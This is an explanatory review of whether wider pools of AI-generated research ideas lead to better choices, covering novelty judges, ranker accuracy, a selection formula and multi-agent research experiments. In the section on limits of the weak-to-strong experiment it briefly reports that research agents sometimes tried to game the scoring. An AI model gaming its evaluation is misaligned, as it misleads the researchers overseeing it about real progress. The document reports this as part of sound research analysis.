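A filter that checks ideas against the literature can fail because the search misses the relevant paper or because the model does not detect the overlap. Nova's check covered preprints from January 2022 to August 2024 in a few areas of AI, so it would have passed an idea published in 2019.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, isolated the second problem by giving models the related papers. They took 1,381 machine learning ideas that experts had scored from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) and asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, to predict the scores for a held-out subset.

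The models nearly always chose the middle of the scale. Their F1 scores averaged between 15 and 17 out of 100 across the five classes, while picking a class at random would score up to about 20. F1 combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Five of the six models scored zero on the "not novel" class, the one a filter most needs to detect. A loop that relies on such a judge would let most unoriginal ideas through.

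Schopf and colleagues found that a model's internal activity contains a better answer than the one it writes. They trained a simple classifier to read that activity at the end of the model's reasoning, which raised the average F1 to between 20 and 25 in nine open models. These scores are about 22% better than the best alternative for each model, but they are still poor, and the three Qwen models never correctly identified an idea as not novel. The method also can't work with closed models, because users can't access their internal activity.

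The models' written explanations were much better than their scores. They mentioned 65% to 80% of the overlaps with earlier work that the experts listed. For now, a lab would do better to have the model list the closest papers and their specific overlaps with the idea, and let a researcher decide whether to reject it.

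## Whether a wider pool leads to a better selected idea

A lab with thousands of ideas may have time to carry out only one or two, so a wider pool is useful mainly if it leads to a better choice. Terwiesch and colleagues treat the quality of each new idea as a random draw. The best idea tends to be better when there are more ideas, when their average quality is higher and when their quality varies more. Variation helps because the lab can discard the bad ideas. Meincke and colleagues therefore expect the best idea in a more diverse pool to be better.

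But the lab gets the idea that its ranker puts first, which may be much worse than the best one in the pool.

### How much the ranker limits the gain

Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that the ideas are independent, and that the ranker's scores have a correlation of r with true quality. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the quality of each idea is

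r × score + √(1 − r²) × luck

where luck averages zero and is unrelated to the score. The ranker picks the highest of N scores. Luck cancels out on average, so the expected quality of the choice is r times the expected highest score. That highest score is about 2.75 for 200 ideas and 3.6 for 4,000.

Studies usually report a ranker's accuracy, or how often it picks the better of two ideas. For two random ideas, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have a correlation of r, and the chance that they point the same way is

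accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation (r) of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy in picking the better of two ideas, and a correlation of 1 corresponds to 100%. Si and colleagues measured 53.3% for the ranker in their 2024 system, which gives an r of about 0.10. Bao and colleagues trained a ranker that reached 69% accuracy in judging the novelty of biology hypotheses, an r of 0.56. They also found that conference reviewers agree with each other about 61% of the time, which is equivalent to an r of 0.34.

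The table shows the expected gain over a randomly chosen idea, in standard deviations, and the chance that the selected idea is of one-in-a-thousand quality.

| r | Gain, 200 ideas | Gain, 4,000 ideas | Chance of a top idea, 200 ideas | Chance of a top idea, 4,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 3.5% | 10% |
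| 1 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 18% | 98% |

Only about 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas in the 2024 experiment were distinct, so eliminating all the repetition would give a lab about 3,800 more distinct ideas. With an r of 0.10, this would improve the selected idea by 0.09 standard deviations. Keeping the 200 ideas and raising r to 0.56 would improve it by 1.27 standard deviations, about 15 times as much.

A pool of 4,000 different ideas almost certainly contains an excellent one, but the weakest ranker in the table would pick such an idea only 0.3% of the time.

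Variety becomes more valuable as the ranker improves. Removing repetition would add 0.48 standard deviations to the selected idea's quality with an r of 0.56, and 0.85 with a perfect ranker (r = 1). Where a program can test every candidate, r may be close to 1.

Judging ideas more carefully may also be better than generating more of them. Suppose r is 0.10 because each score contains a lot of random error. Scoring 200 ideas 20 times each takes as many judgements as scoring 4,000 ideas once. Averaging the 20 scores would raise r to 0.41 and the gain to 1.13, compared with 0.36 for the larger pool. Averaging helps only if the errors differ from one scoring to the next, and a ranker that overrates fashionable methods will probably do so all 20 times.

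### How far to trust the numbers

The estimate of 0.10 is rough. Si and colleagues tested their ranker on the top and bottom quarters of the ideas by average reviewer score, checking whether it put each one in the correct half. These ideas are easier to tell apart than random pairs, so 53.3% on this test implies an r of only about 0.07.

Noise in the human ratings, by contrast, lowers the ranker's measured r. Each idea had only two to four reviewers. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and ran the same test with one group's scores against the other's, the groups agreed just 56.1% of the time. Correcting for this noise raises the ranker's r to about 0.14, if true quality means the opinion of a very large panel.

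The sample was also small. The accuracies reported for the five automatic judges are all multiples of 1/60, so the test probably used 60 ideas. In that case, the ranker got 32 right, two more than guessing would give on average. This result is consistent with an r of either zero or 0.3.

Another assumption is that idea quality follows a bell curve, but research may produce a few ideas that are far better than the rest. If quality followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the best of 4,000 ideas would beat the best of 200 by 3 standard deviations instead of 0.85. Capturing all of that difference would take a perfect ranker, and a weak one would miss most of it.

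The formula also assumes that making the pool more varied leaves the average and spread of quality unchanged. If the average changes by d and the spread is multiplied by k, the chosen idea's expected quality becomes d + k × r × m, where m is the expected highest score. In a pool of 200 ideas, a prompt that widens the spread by 20% adds only about 0.05 standard deviations to the chosen idea's expected quality if r is 0.10, so a small drop in average quality would cancel the benefit. If r is 0.56, the prompt adds 0.31.

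Pushing a model away from the ideas that people have could add variety but may well lower average quality. Experts gave low ratings to proposals with no human counterpart, and Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that those directions are weaker, not that people overlooked good opportunities.

The product ideas studied by Terwiesch and colleagues show how much average quality can matter. GPT-4's ideas were less diverse than the students', but customers said they were more likely to buy the products GPT-4 proposed, and its ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. If the two pools were equally large and had the same spread of quality, GPT-4's average would have to be about one standard deviation higher to produce that result. Removing all the repetition from the 2024 research pools would improve even a perfect ranker's choice by less than that.

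When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite the human ideas in its own style, purchase intent hardly changed, so more persuasive writing doesn't explain the result. But customers can judge a cheap product from a paragraph far more easily than researchers can judge an experiment from a proposal.

### The same pool with a different selector

Si and colleagues' 2024 experiment directly tested a better selector. Forty-nine experts each wrote one idea, and the system's ranker chose 49 of the system's ideas on the same topics. For a third group, the study's first author picked 49 ideas from the system's output by hand. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews.

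| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | Model ideas picked by the ranker | Model ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Picking ideas by hand from the same pool raised the overall score by 0.49 points. Only 17 of the 49 hand-picked ideas were also among the ranker's choices. If those 17 had the same scores in both groups, the other 32 must have scored 0.75 points higher on average than the ideas they replaced. By the formula, removing all the repetition while keeping the automatic ranker would have added only about 0.1 points.

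This evidence is modest because one person made all the selections and may have shared the reviewers' tastes. Si and colleagues also compared each group of model ideas with the human ideas, but didn't test for a significant difference between the two groups of model ideas.

The ranker had looked much better during development. Si and colleagues took 1,200 papers submitted to a 2024 machine learning conference, rewrote them as proposals and paired accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs, and GPT-4o in 61.1%. After one round of the tournament, the ranker's top ten papers had an average review score 0.56 points higher than its bottom ten. The gap was 1.73 after five rounds, which fits the argument for repeated judging, but it fell to 1.30 after a sixth.

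But these proposals came from finished papers, so the researchers already knew the results and had probably dropped or repaired methods that failed. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or reviews in training. It was much less accurate on new ideas, so a lab probably should not choose a ranker by its accuracy on published papers alone.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

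Reviewers' scores are only predictions of how a project will turn out. To check these predictions, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 experiment (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025). Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

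| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures. The model ideas lost their original lead and ended up below the human ideas on all four, but those final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study is too small to show that the human ideas were better.

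Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated both groups about equally on code quality and how closely the paper followed the original idea. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they made about three changes per idea in each group. For six model ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

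The first reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that a model-generated idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might not work. Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods barely beat a simple baseline, took too many resources to run or lacked important comparisons. One model-generated idea also required a dataset that didn't exist.

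For selection, the correlation between scores before and after the work matters more than the average drop, because a ranker could still pick the best idea if every idea lost two points. The correlation for overall quality was −0.09 among model ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. The correlation for excitement was −0.32 among model ideas.

If r is near zero for model ideas, choosing the top-rated one from 4,000 is no better than taking one at random. The study can't establish that r is near zero, because with 24 ideas a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Noise in both sets of reviews also pulls the correlation towards zero, as does the earlier round of selection that all the model ideas had been through, which left fewer obviously bad ones.

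The winner's curse may account for part of the drop. An idea chosen for its high score usually owes some of that score to luck, so it tends to score lower when it is measured again. But the system's ranker or the first author chose these ideas before the reviewers scored them, so the curse would inflate the reviewers' scores only if the reviewers made the same mistakes as whoever chose the ideas, such as being impressed by an ambitious evaluation plan.

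Models can make that kind of mistake too. In a blind test of 26 pairs, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* compared the version of an idea its authors had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. The rewrite may not always be worse, but the judge had no evidence that it would work.

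### Automatic judges and scientists' own ratings

Bao and colleagues provide much more data on automatic judges. They sent scientists five model-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists rated each one for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true and their willingness to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

Three language models then rated the same hypotheses on the same scales. None of the models' ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models gave most hypotheses a moderately high score, and encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference. Letting a model search the literature or adopt a scientist's persona when judging helped only marginally, though this doesn't show whether either would help a model generate ideas.

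Bao and colleagues also tested accuracy on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the judge scored the hypotheses separately or compared them directly.

| Accuracy | Novelty, separate scores | Novelty, direct comparison | Feasibility, separate scores | Feasibility, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% | 41% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% | 40% | 56% |
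| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% | 36% | 58% |

The paper's conclusion that automatic judges perform near chance is based on scores given to each hypothesis separately. Some of those accuracies are well below 50%, probably because the judges often gave two hypotheses the same score and a tie counted as an error. Judges are more accurate when they compare two hypotheses directly, which supports the tournament design in Si and colleagues' system. But the answers from direct comparison were unstable when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning.

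They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. In biology, it was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. In social science, it was right 64%, 62% and 67% of the time. The two hypotheses in each pair seem to have been neighbours in a scientist's ranking. Neighbours are harder to tell apart than random pairs, so the formula may understate this model's r.

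Bao and colleagues note that these accuracies exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers. That comparison is loose because the reviewers assessed complete papers, mostly in different fields and on different scales. The result still shows that scientists' ratings contain patterns a model can learn, and that a small trained model can beat larger untrained ones.

However, predicting a scientist's rating of a hypothesis differs from predicting whether the hypothesis is true. Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Of these three ratings, the rated likelihood of being true had by far the strongest link with willingness to adopt.

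A ranker trained on such ratings could therefore discard the variety that a wider pool adds. If it rewards feasibility and probability, it will tend to choose the ideas closest to what researchers already think, whereas rewarding novelty will tend to favor the ideas furthest from it. Some of the preference for familiar ideas may be justified, since the researchers had usually tested their own hypotheses and had reason to believe them. A lab would need to decide how much weight to give each rating before it could tell whether extra variety had helped.

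### Training models to predict results

Experimental results are a better target for prediction than opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a single paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and asked it which method would win on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included a method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

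The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Training the model to write out its reasoning first removed this gain, perhaps because the reasoning it was trained on came from an untrained model that was close to guessing.

On a harder set of 45 pairs from natural language processing, the system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so the test doesn't establish how large the system's advantage is. But it suggests that people find this kind of prediction very hard, even in their own field.

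The most relevant test used 33 pairs from the execution project, about half of them involving model-generated ideas. The system got 21 pairs right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, the existing method it was supposed to improve on. Predicting whether an idea will beat its baseline can help discard weak proposals, but it doesn't show which of 200 new ideas is best.

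Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on results from public leaderboards. The model picked the better of two methods 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its choice was right 71.35% of the time.

These accuracies probably overstate how well the model would rank a real pool. Mule and colleagues left out near-ties, keeping only pairs whose results differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. The leaderboards list methods that somebody thought worth testing and reporting, while an idea pool contains many proposals that are vague, impractical or nearly equal in quality.

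Other groups train on citations, which are available for far more papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period. Their best model identified the more cited paper 82.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training, so large models can already predict fairly well which papers attract citations. The pairs were fairly easy to judge, because one paper in each had significantly more citations than the other.

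Papers on popular topics also get more citations, and models already tend to favour those topics. Tong and colleagues then used their judge to train an idea generator, rewarding each idea by how many alternatives it beat. If many labs did this with similar judges, their generators could converge on the same kinds of idea, much as preference training may narrow the range of a model's answers. The judge's preference for the trained generator's ideas is also weak evidence that they are better, since the generator was trained to score well with that judge.

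Even an accurate forecast of results or citations may not be enough to decide what a particular lab should do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) treats choosing a project's next direction as a separate task because the choice depends on the project's circumstances. For example, a lab with years of data on one disease might sensibly choose an idea that would rank low for other labs.

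### Tests of variety and selection together

The calculation predicts that extra variety will help a little with a weak ranker and more with a good one. Testing this would require pools that differ mainly in variety, the same selection procedure for each pool, and a trustworthy measure of the chosen idea's quality. None of the studies described so far does all of this for research ideas.

Nova, the planned-search system from the previous section, comes fairly close to showing that a wider pool leads to a better selected idea, since it beat its competitors both on the number of distinct ideas and in experts' choices. But the different papers it used and its extra rounds could have raised quality even if the added variety had no effect.

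*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* varies diversity at a different stage, when selecting which ideas to develop. For each of ten topics, a model wrote 16 rough ideas. A program then picked four for a resource-intensive rewrite that added details such as datasets, baselines and a plan. Every selection method started from the same pool, so differences in generation can't explain the results.

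The program picked ideas by maximal marginal relevance, which rewards a high rank and penalises similarity to ideas already chosen:

score = 0.65 × 1/(1 + rank) − 0.35 × highest similarity to a chosen idea

Suppose the best remaining idea has rank 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to one already chosen, which gives it a score of 0.01. The next idea has rank 2 and a similarity of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.11, so the program picks it instead.

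The study counted the final ideas that were both distinct and strong (scored at least 6 out of 10 by a model judge). The table shows averages over ten runs, each covering all ten topics.

| Method | Strong, distinct ideas | Near-duplicate share | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ideas, no rewriting | 0 | 2.2% | 3.88 |
| Top-ranked ideas, no rewriting | 0 | 7.2% | 2.74 |
| Rewrite all | 21.8 | 23.8% | 6.39 |
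| Rewrite four at random | 22.2 | 18.6% | 6.00 |
| Rewrite four diverse ideas | 23.7 | 17.2% | 6.25 |

Choosing for diversity produced 7% more strong, distinct ideas than choosing at random. Rewriting had a much larger effect, since no ideas were strong without it. Part of the effect of rewriting comes from the scoring rules, which reward the details it adds. Rewritten ideas were also more likely to be near-duplicates, perhaps because the model added similar plans to different ideas.

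The ranker's top choices averaged 2.74, compared with 3.88 for the first ideas on the list, so using the ranker was worse than not ranking. A larger pool could make the final choice even worse, because it gives such a ranker more chances to pick an idea it overrates.

The study used a single 3-billion-parameter model, very small by current standards, both to write and to judge the ideas. When other models judged a sample of 72 ideas, their judgments agreed that rewriting helped but differed on which way of choosing ideas was best. The measure also counts distinct ideas, so it favours a method that avoids duplicates even if its single best idea is no better. That may be the right measure for a lab that can run several projects, but the small advantage for diversity doesn't show that a lab running only one would choose a better project.

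A high score in a ranking based on later publications could reflect vagueness rather than a better choice, as in the earlier comparisons with human papers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models propose up to five ideas from a field's past literature, then checked whether later papers pursued them. Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also rated broader in an assessment that did not use the outcomes. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the Qwen2.5 models' advantage came from this breadth.

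## Groups of research agents: variety and results observed together

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a computer for running code. Several research teams have had groups of agents work on the same problem. If the agents also test their ideas, researchers can measure both how varied the ideas were and how well they performed in one experiment, which they can't do with proposals that exist only on paper.

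### Groups that discuss a proposal

The agents in the study by Chen, Tong and colleagues only discussed research topics. Each group talked for several rounds, and an editor agent then turned the discussion into one research proposal. Every type of group held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, and the study produced more than 10,000 proposals in total. Most of the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, so the study mainly compares the agents' roles and who deferred to whom.

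Groups of early-career researchers with no leader produced the most varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied, with a score of 4.65. The order was reversed for quality, with the experts averaging 8.50 out of 10 and the early-career groups 7.88. Groups that mixed senior, mid-career and early-career researchers averaged 8.32 for quality.

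The expert groups' proposals may have varied little because several personas had to settle on each one. A linguist, a statistician and a biologist may be able to agree only on something general, and similar panels may agree on much the same thing each time. Personas from many backgrounds did make a single model's product ideas more varied, but in those experiments each session had its own persona, and its ideas went straight into the pool.

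Agents with senior personas who discussed as equals produced more varied proposals than juniors in the same arrangement, so seniority alone did not cause the narrowing. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that combining expertise with hierarchy reduces variety.

They also report falling returns from larger groups. The Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplying back gives scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so four extra agents added only about 0.2 effective ideas. (These scores are far below 8.08, so the two experiments probably measured different collections of proposals.)

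The ratio exaggerates the problem. Each discussion produces one proposal, however many agents take part, so there is no reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to group size. If the score had stayed at 3.1, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.44. But seven agents write more than twice as many messages per round as three, and a lab could use the extra computation to run more discussions instead.

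Keeping the agents apart for part of the time helped keep their ideas varied. In one format, each agent wrote down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, and these discussions started with the most variety. In another, the agents split into small random subgroups that could not read each other's messages. Variety recovered midway through these discussions, and the agents kept criticising each other for longer.

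But the benefit depended on the model. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, subgroups reduced variety, although the personas also differed in that comparison. GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every format, which is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that the narrowing comes mainly from how agents interact rather than from the model.

The quality scores are the weakest part of the evidence, because DeepSeek-V3 judged proposals that it had mostly written itself. The Vendi score, which measured diversity, agreed with the majority view of five PhD students in 87% of comparisons, but nobody checked the quality scores this way. The junior groups also scored highest on workability. A difference of 0.6 points in average quality is therefore weak evidence about which groups produced the best single proposal, and nobody carried out any of the proposals.

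### Nine agents with nine starting points

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Every idea could be scored by an experiment. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

The models in the main experiment had to say which of two chatbot answers was better. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. If the student simply copies its teacher, it copies the mistakes too. A good method gets the student to use what it already knows to see past them. The score is the performance gap recovered:

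PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is the score of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Together they used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own computing environment but could post findings to a shared forum and download the others' code.

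The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the experiment, one agent was to try tools for examining a model's internals, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine, given no directions, improved more slowly and ended at a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

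To track variety, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven method families, such as data filtering, ensembles, or self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). At each point in the run, they calculated the entropy of the families across the agents still working, in bits and without normalizing it. If six of the nine agents are working on self-training and the other three have each chosen a different family, the entropy is 1.45 bits. The maximum for nine agents is 3.17 bits, reached when each works in a different family.

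The team without directions soon converged on a few families of ideas, mostly self-training, while the team with directions stayed spread out. The directions partly guarantee this difference, since an agent told to think about reweighting data will tend to propose ways to do that. The entropy curve therefore mainly confirms that the directions worked and that their effect lasted. The evidence that variety improved the result is the gap between 0.97 and roughly 0.7.

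### Why variety can pay when experiments score the ideas

Suppose each direction independently has a 20% chance of containing a strong method, and one agent is enough to find it. The table compares a team that tests everything and keeps the best with a team that must pick one direction without testing.

| Directions tried by nine agents | Chance of a strong method, with testing | Chance of a strong method, without testing |
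|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% |
| 9 | 87% | 20% |

An experiment that scores every idea ranks them almost perfectly, and variety helps most when ranking is this accurate. Failed directions use some of the team's computation but don't affect the final choice.

The weak-to-strong problem seems to have suited this kind of search. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. One method trains the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, and then on all of them (0.68). The best of the five finds a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better answers from worse ones, and gives more weight to the teacher's labels when they agree with that pattern (0.93). All five easily beat the human score, so many different approaches worked, though some worked much better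 than others.

Spreading out also has a drawback that the table leaves out. If a direction can succeed only after three agents have worked on it, nine agents in nine directions will find nothing, while nine agents split evenly across three directions will succeed 49% of the time. A shared forum reduces this problem because agents can join a direction once it starts to look promising.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried an approach closer to generate and rank, in which Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance and the agents worked from it. Progress was much worse. The pool was concentrated in a few directions, again including self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but did not work, and the agents used computation on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after an early bad result. These observations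 come from the researchers' development notes, not a full experiment, but they point to two separate weaknesses of a pool written before any testing, and more variety would fix only the concentration in a few directions.

The notes also compare agents with evolutionary search. If a good method fails because one setting makes training diverge, evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction because of the low score. An agent can read the training log, change the setting and run the method again. How much a team benefits from varied directions therefore depends partly on whether it can tell when a failure comes from poor execution rather than a bad idea.

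Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues go a little further and call it debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". Volume or diversity may make up for taste where a test costs a few dollars and takes an hour or two. But carrying out one of Si and colleagues' ideas took about 100 hours, which is too long for a lab to try nine directions to see which works.

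### How much one pair of teams can show

The comparison rests on one team with directions and one without. The agents in a team read each other's findings, so a lucky discovery by one can improve the results of all nine. A second pair of teams might have differed by less or by more. The published uncertainty bands for the entropy come from resampling agents within each team, so they can't capture variation between teams.

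The directions were also hints from somebody at Anthropic who thought a model's internals and the weighting of data were worth exploring. Those hints might have helped even if all nine agents had received the same one. Testing a third team with a single shared direction would have separated the effect of the hint from the effect of giving agents different directions.

The winner's curse may also inflate the final score, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions. Agents in this experiment and its follow-up sometimes tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught. But the best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second method the researchers tried recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

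The researchers also tested one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the gain was only half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method. According to the technical report, however, it was a method that models the teacher's errors statistically, which had a PGR of 0.78 and was not the best. The method relied on the large model having clear preferences between two answers, and those preferences were too weak. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

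We can't tell from one failed transfer whether the agents' other methods would also have failed, but it does show that a cheap experiment ranks methods imperfectly when the real goal is something it doesn't measure. Variety then has a second use, because a lab can run the expensive test on several different methods, whereas five variants of the top scorer might all fail for the same reason.

### A follow-up with human ideas

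A larger experiment from August 2026 casts some doubt on the April result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to reduce one fault in a small model, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) or compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted the result for the others to see.

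A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes. Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and the method's score for that fault is the geometric mean across them, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. Thirty runs started from one of these ideas, which all five agents shared, and 30 runs started without one. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

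If detailed proposals from specialists don't help, a few vague hints from people seem less likely to explain the April result. But even the runs without a human idea used human knowledge, because every team began by compiling a survey of published methods. The comparison therefore tests only who chooses the starting direction.

A separate test on jailbreaks is closer to the April design. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran seven teams of each of three types: teams with no human idea, teams with one idea shared by all five agents, and teams in which each agent had a different idea. The three types' results were within each other's margins of error, and the teams with no human idea had the highest average. This suggests that variety at the start is not enough to improve results.

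The entropy over eight method families explains much of this. Teams with five different ideas started wider than teams with a shared idea, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, or about 3.7 equally common families compared with 2.8. The difference disappeared within about the first 20 of the around 150 methods tried in a run. In the second half, all three types were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

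The April team with directions stayed varied, but the August teams did not. The follow-up is good evidence that a varied start helps little if the agents then converge. It doesn't show what would have happened if the five agents had kept to different families for the whole run.

Several other differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. The August ideas were specific, whereas the April directions were vague, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already found that agents do worse when they commit to specific ideas early. The August agents also ran on a newer model, which may need less help, and were explicitly allowed to abandon the human idea after giving it a fair trial. Five agents that have all read the same survey also resemble a model that writes several ideas from one set of papers, a setup that narrowed the range of ideas in the retrieval experiments.

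Chance is the simplest explanation. The August test compared 21 teams and the April test compared two, so the August result deserves more weight on the question it tested. Repeating the April experiment with seven teams on each side would cost about $250,000 at the original price. A smaller task would be enough if it had as many workable ways to solve it.

### Narrowing before and after the evidence

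Agents that see results may narrow their ideas because one approach is working better, whereas a model that writes 4,000 ideas and keeps repeating the same few has learned nothing along the way. On jailbreaks and one other fault, the August agents switched from one style of training to another when the second began to score better. Low entropy late in such a run may mean that the search has found a better approach.

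Other cases look more like habit. Anthropic says in its summary of the August study that the agents mostly converged on methods favoured in the research literature and then improved them. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used a single published technique, in which the model learns from those of its own answers that don't give in to the user. The best of these methods closed only 26% of the gap, the lowest figure for any of the ten faults, so the agents' reliance on the technique can't be explained by its having nearly solved the problem.

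Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether a novelty filter would help. A model with web search rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100, and the agents could train only proposals that scored above 60.

| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Share of the gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

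The filter did not worsen the benchmark scores and may have improved them on sycophancy, where the agents had been most repetitive. But the unfiltered system's best sycophancy score is 23%, 26% or 29% in different comparisons within the study, so part of the 11-point gain could be chance. In a separate audit, another model held conversations designed to provoke each fault. There the filtered method did worse than the unfiltered one on sycophancy, despite its benchmark gain, but was much safer on power seeking, where the two had tied on the benchmarks.

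The study also found no link between how broadly the agents searched and how well they scored. Across the ten faults, variety stayed flat or fell slightly while the best score rose. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far cannot fall during a run. The comparison between whole teams on jailbreaks is better evidence.

Sharing results appears to have been worth the risk of making the agents' ideas too similar. When the five agents working on sycophancy could no longer read each other's findings on the forum, the score fell from 23% to 17%. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29% to 21%. The forum and the survey give the agents a common starting point, which should make their ideas more alike, but they also keep the agents from repeating failures. Neither effect is certain, because each figure comes from a single run and the scores vary widely.

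### Nine hundred agents on a shared server

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes the largest group so far, 936 agents that 35 human-run laboratories operated for twelve weeks in the autumn of 2026. People chose the broad topics and the budgets, and the agents chose hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote 936 studies, mostly about language models. The laboratories themselves reported how much people intervened, as Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* points out, so the agents may have had more help than the rules allowed.

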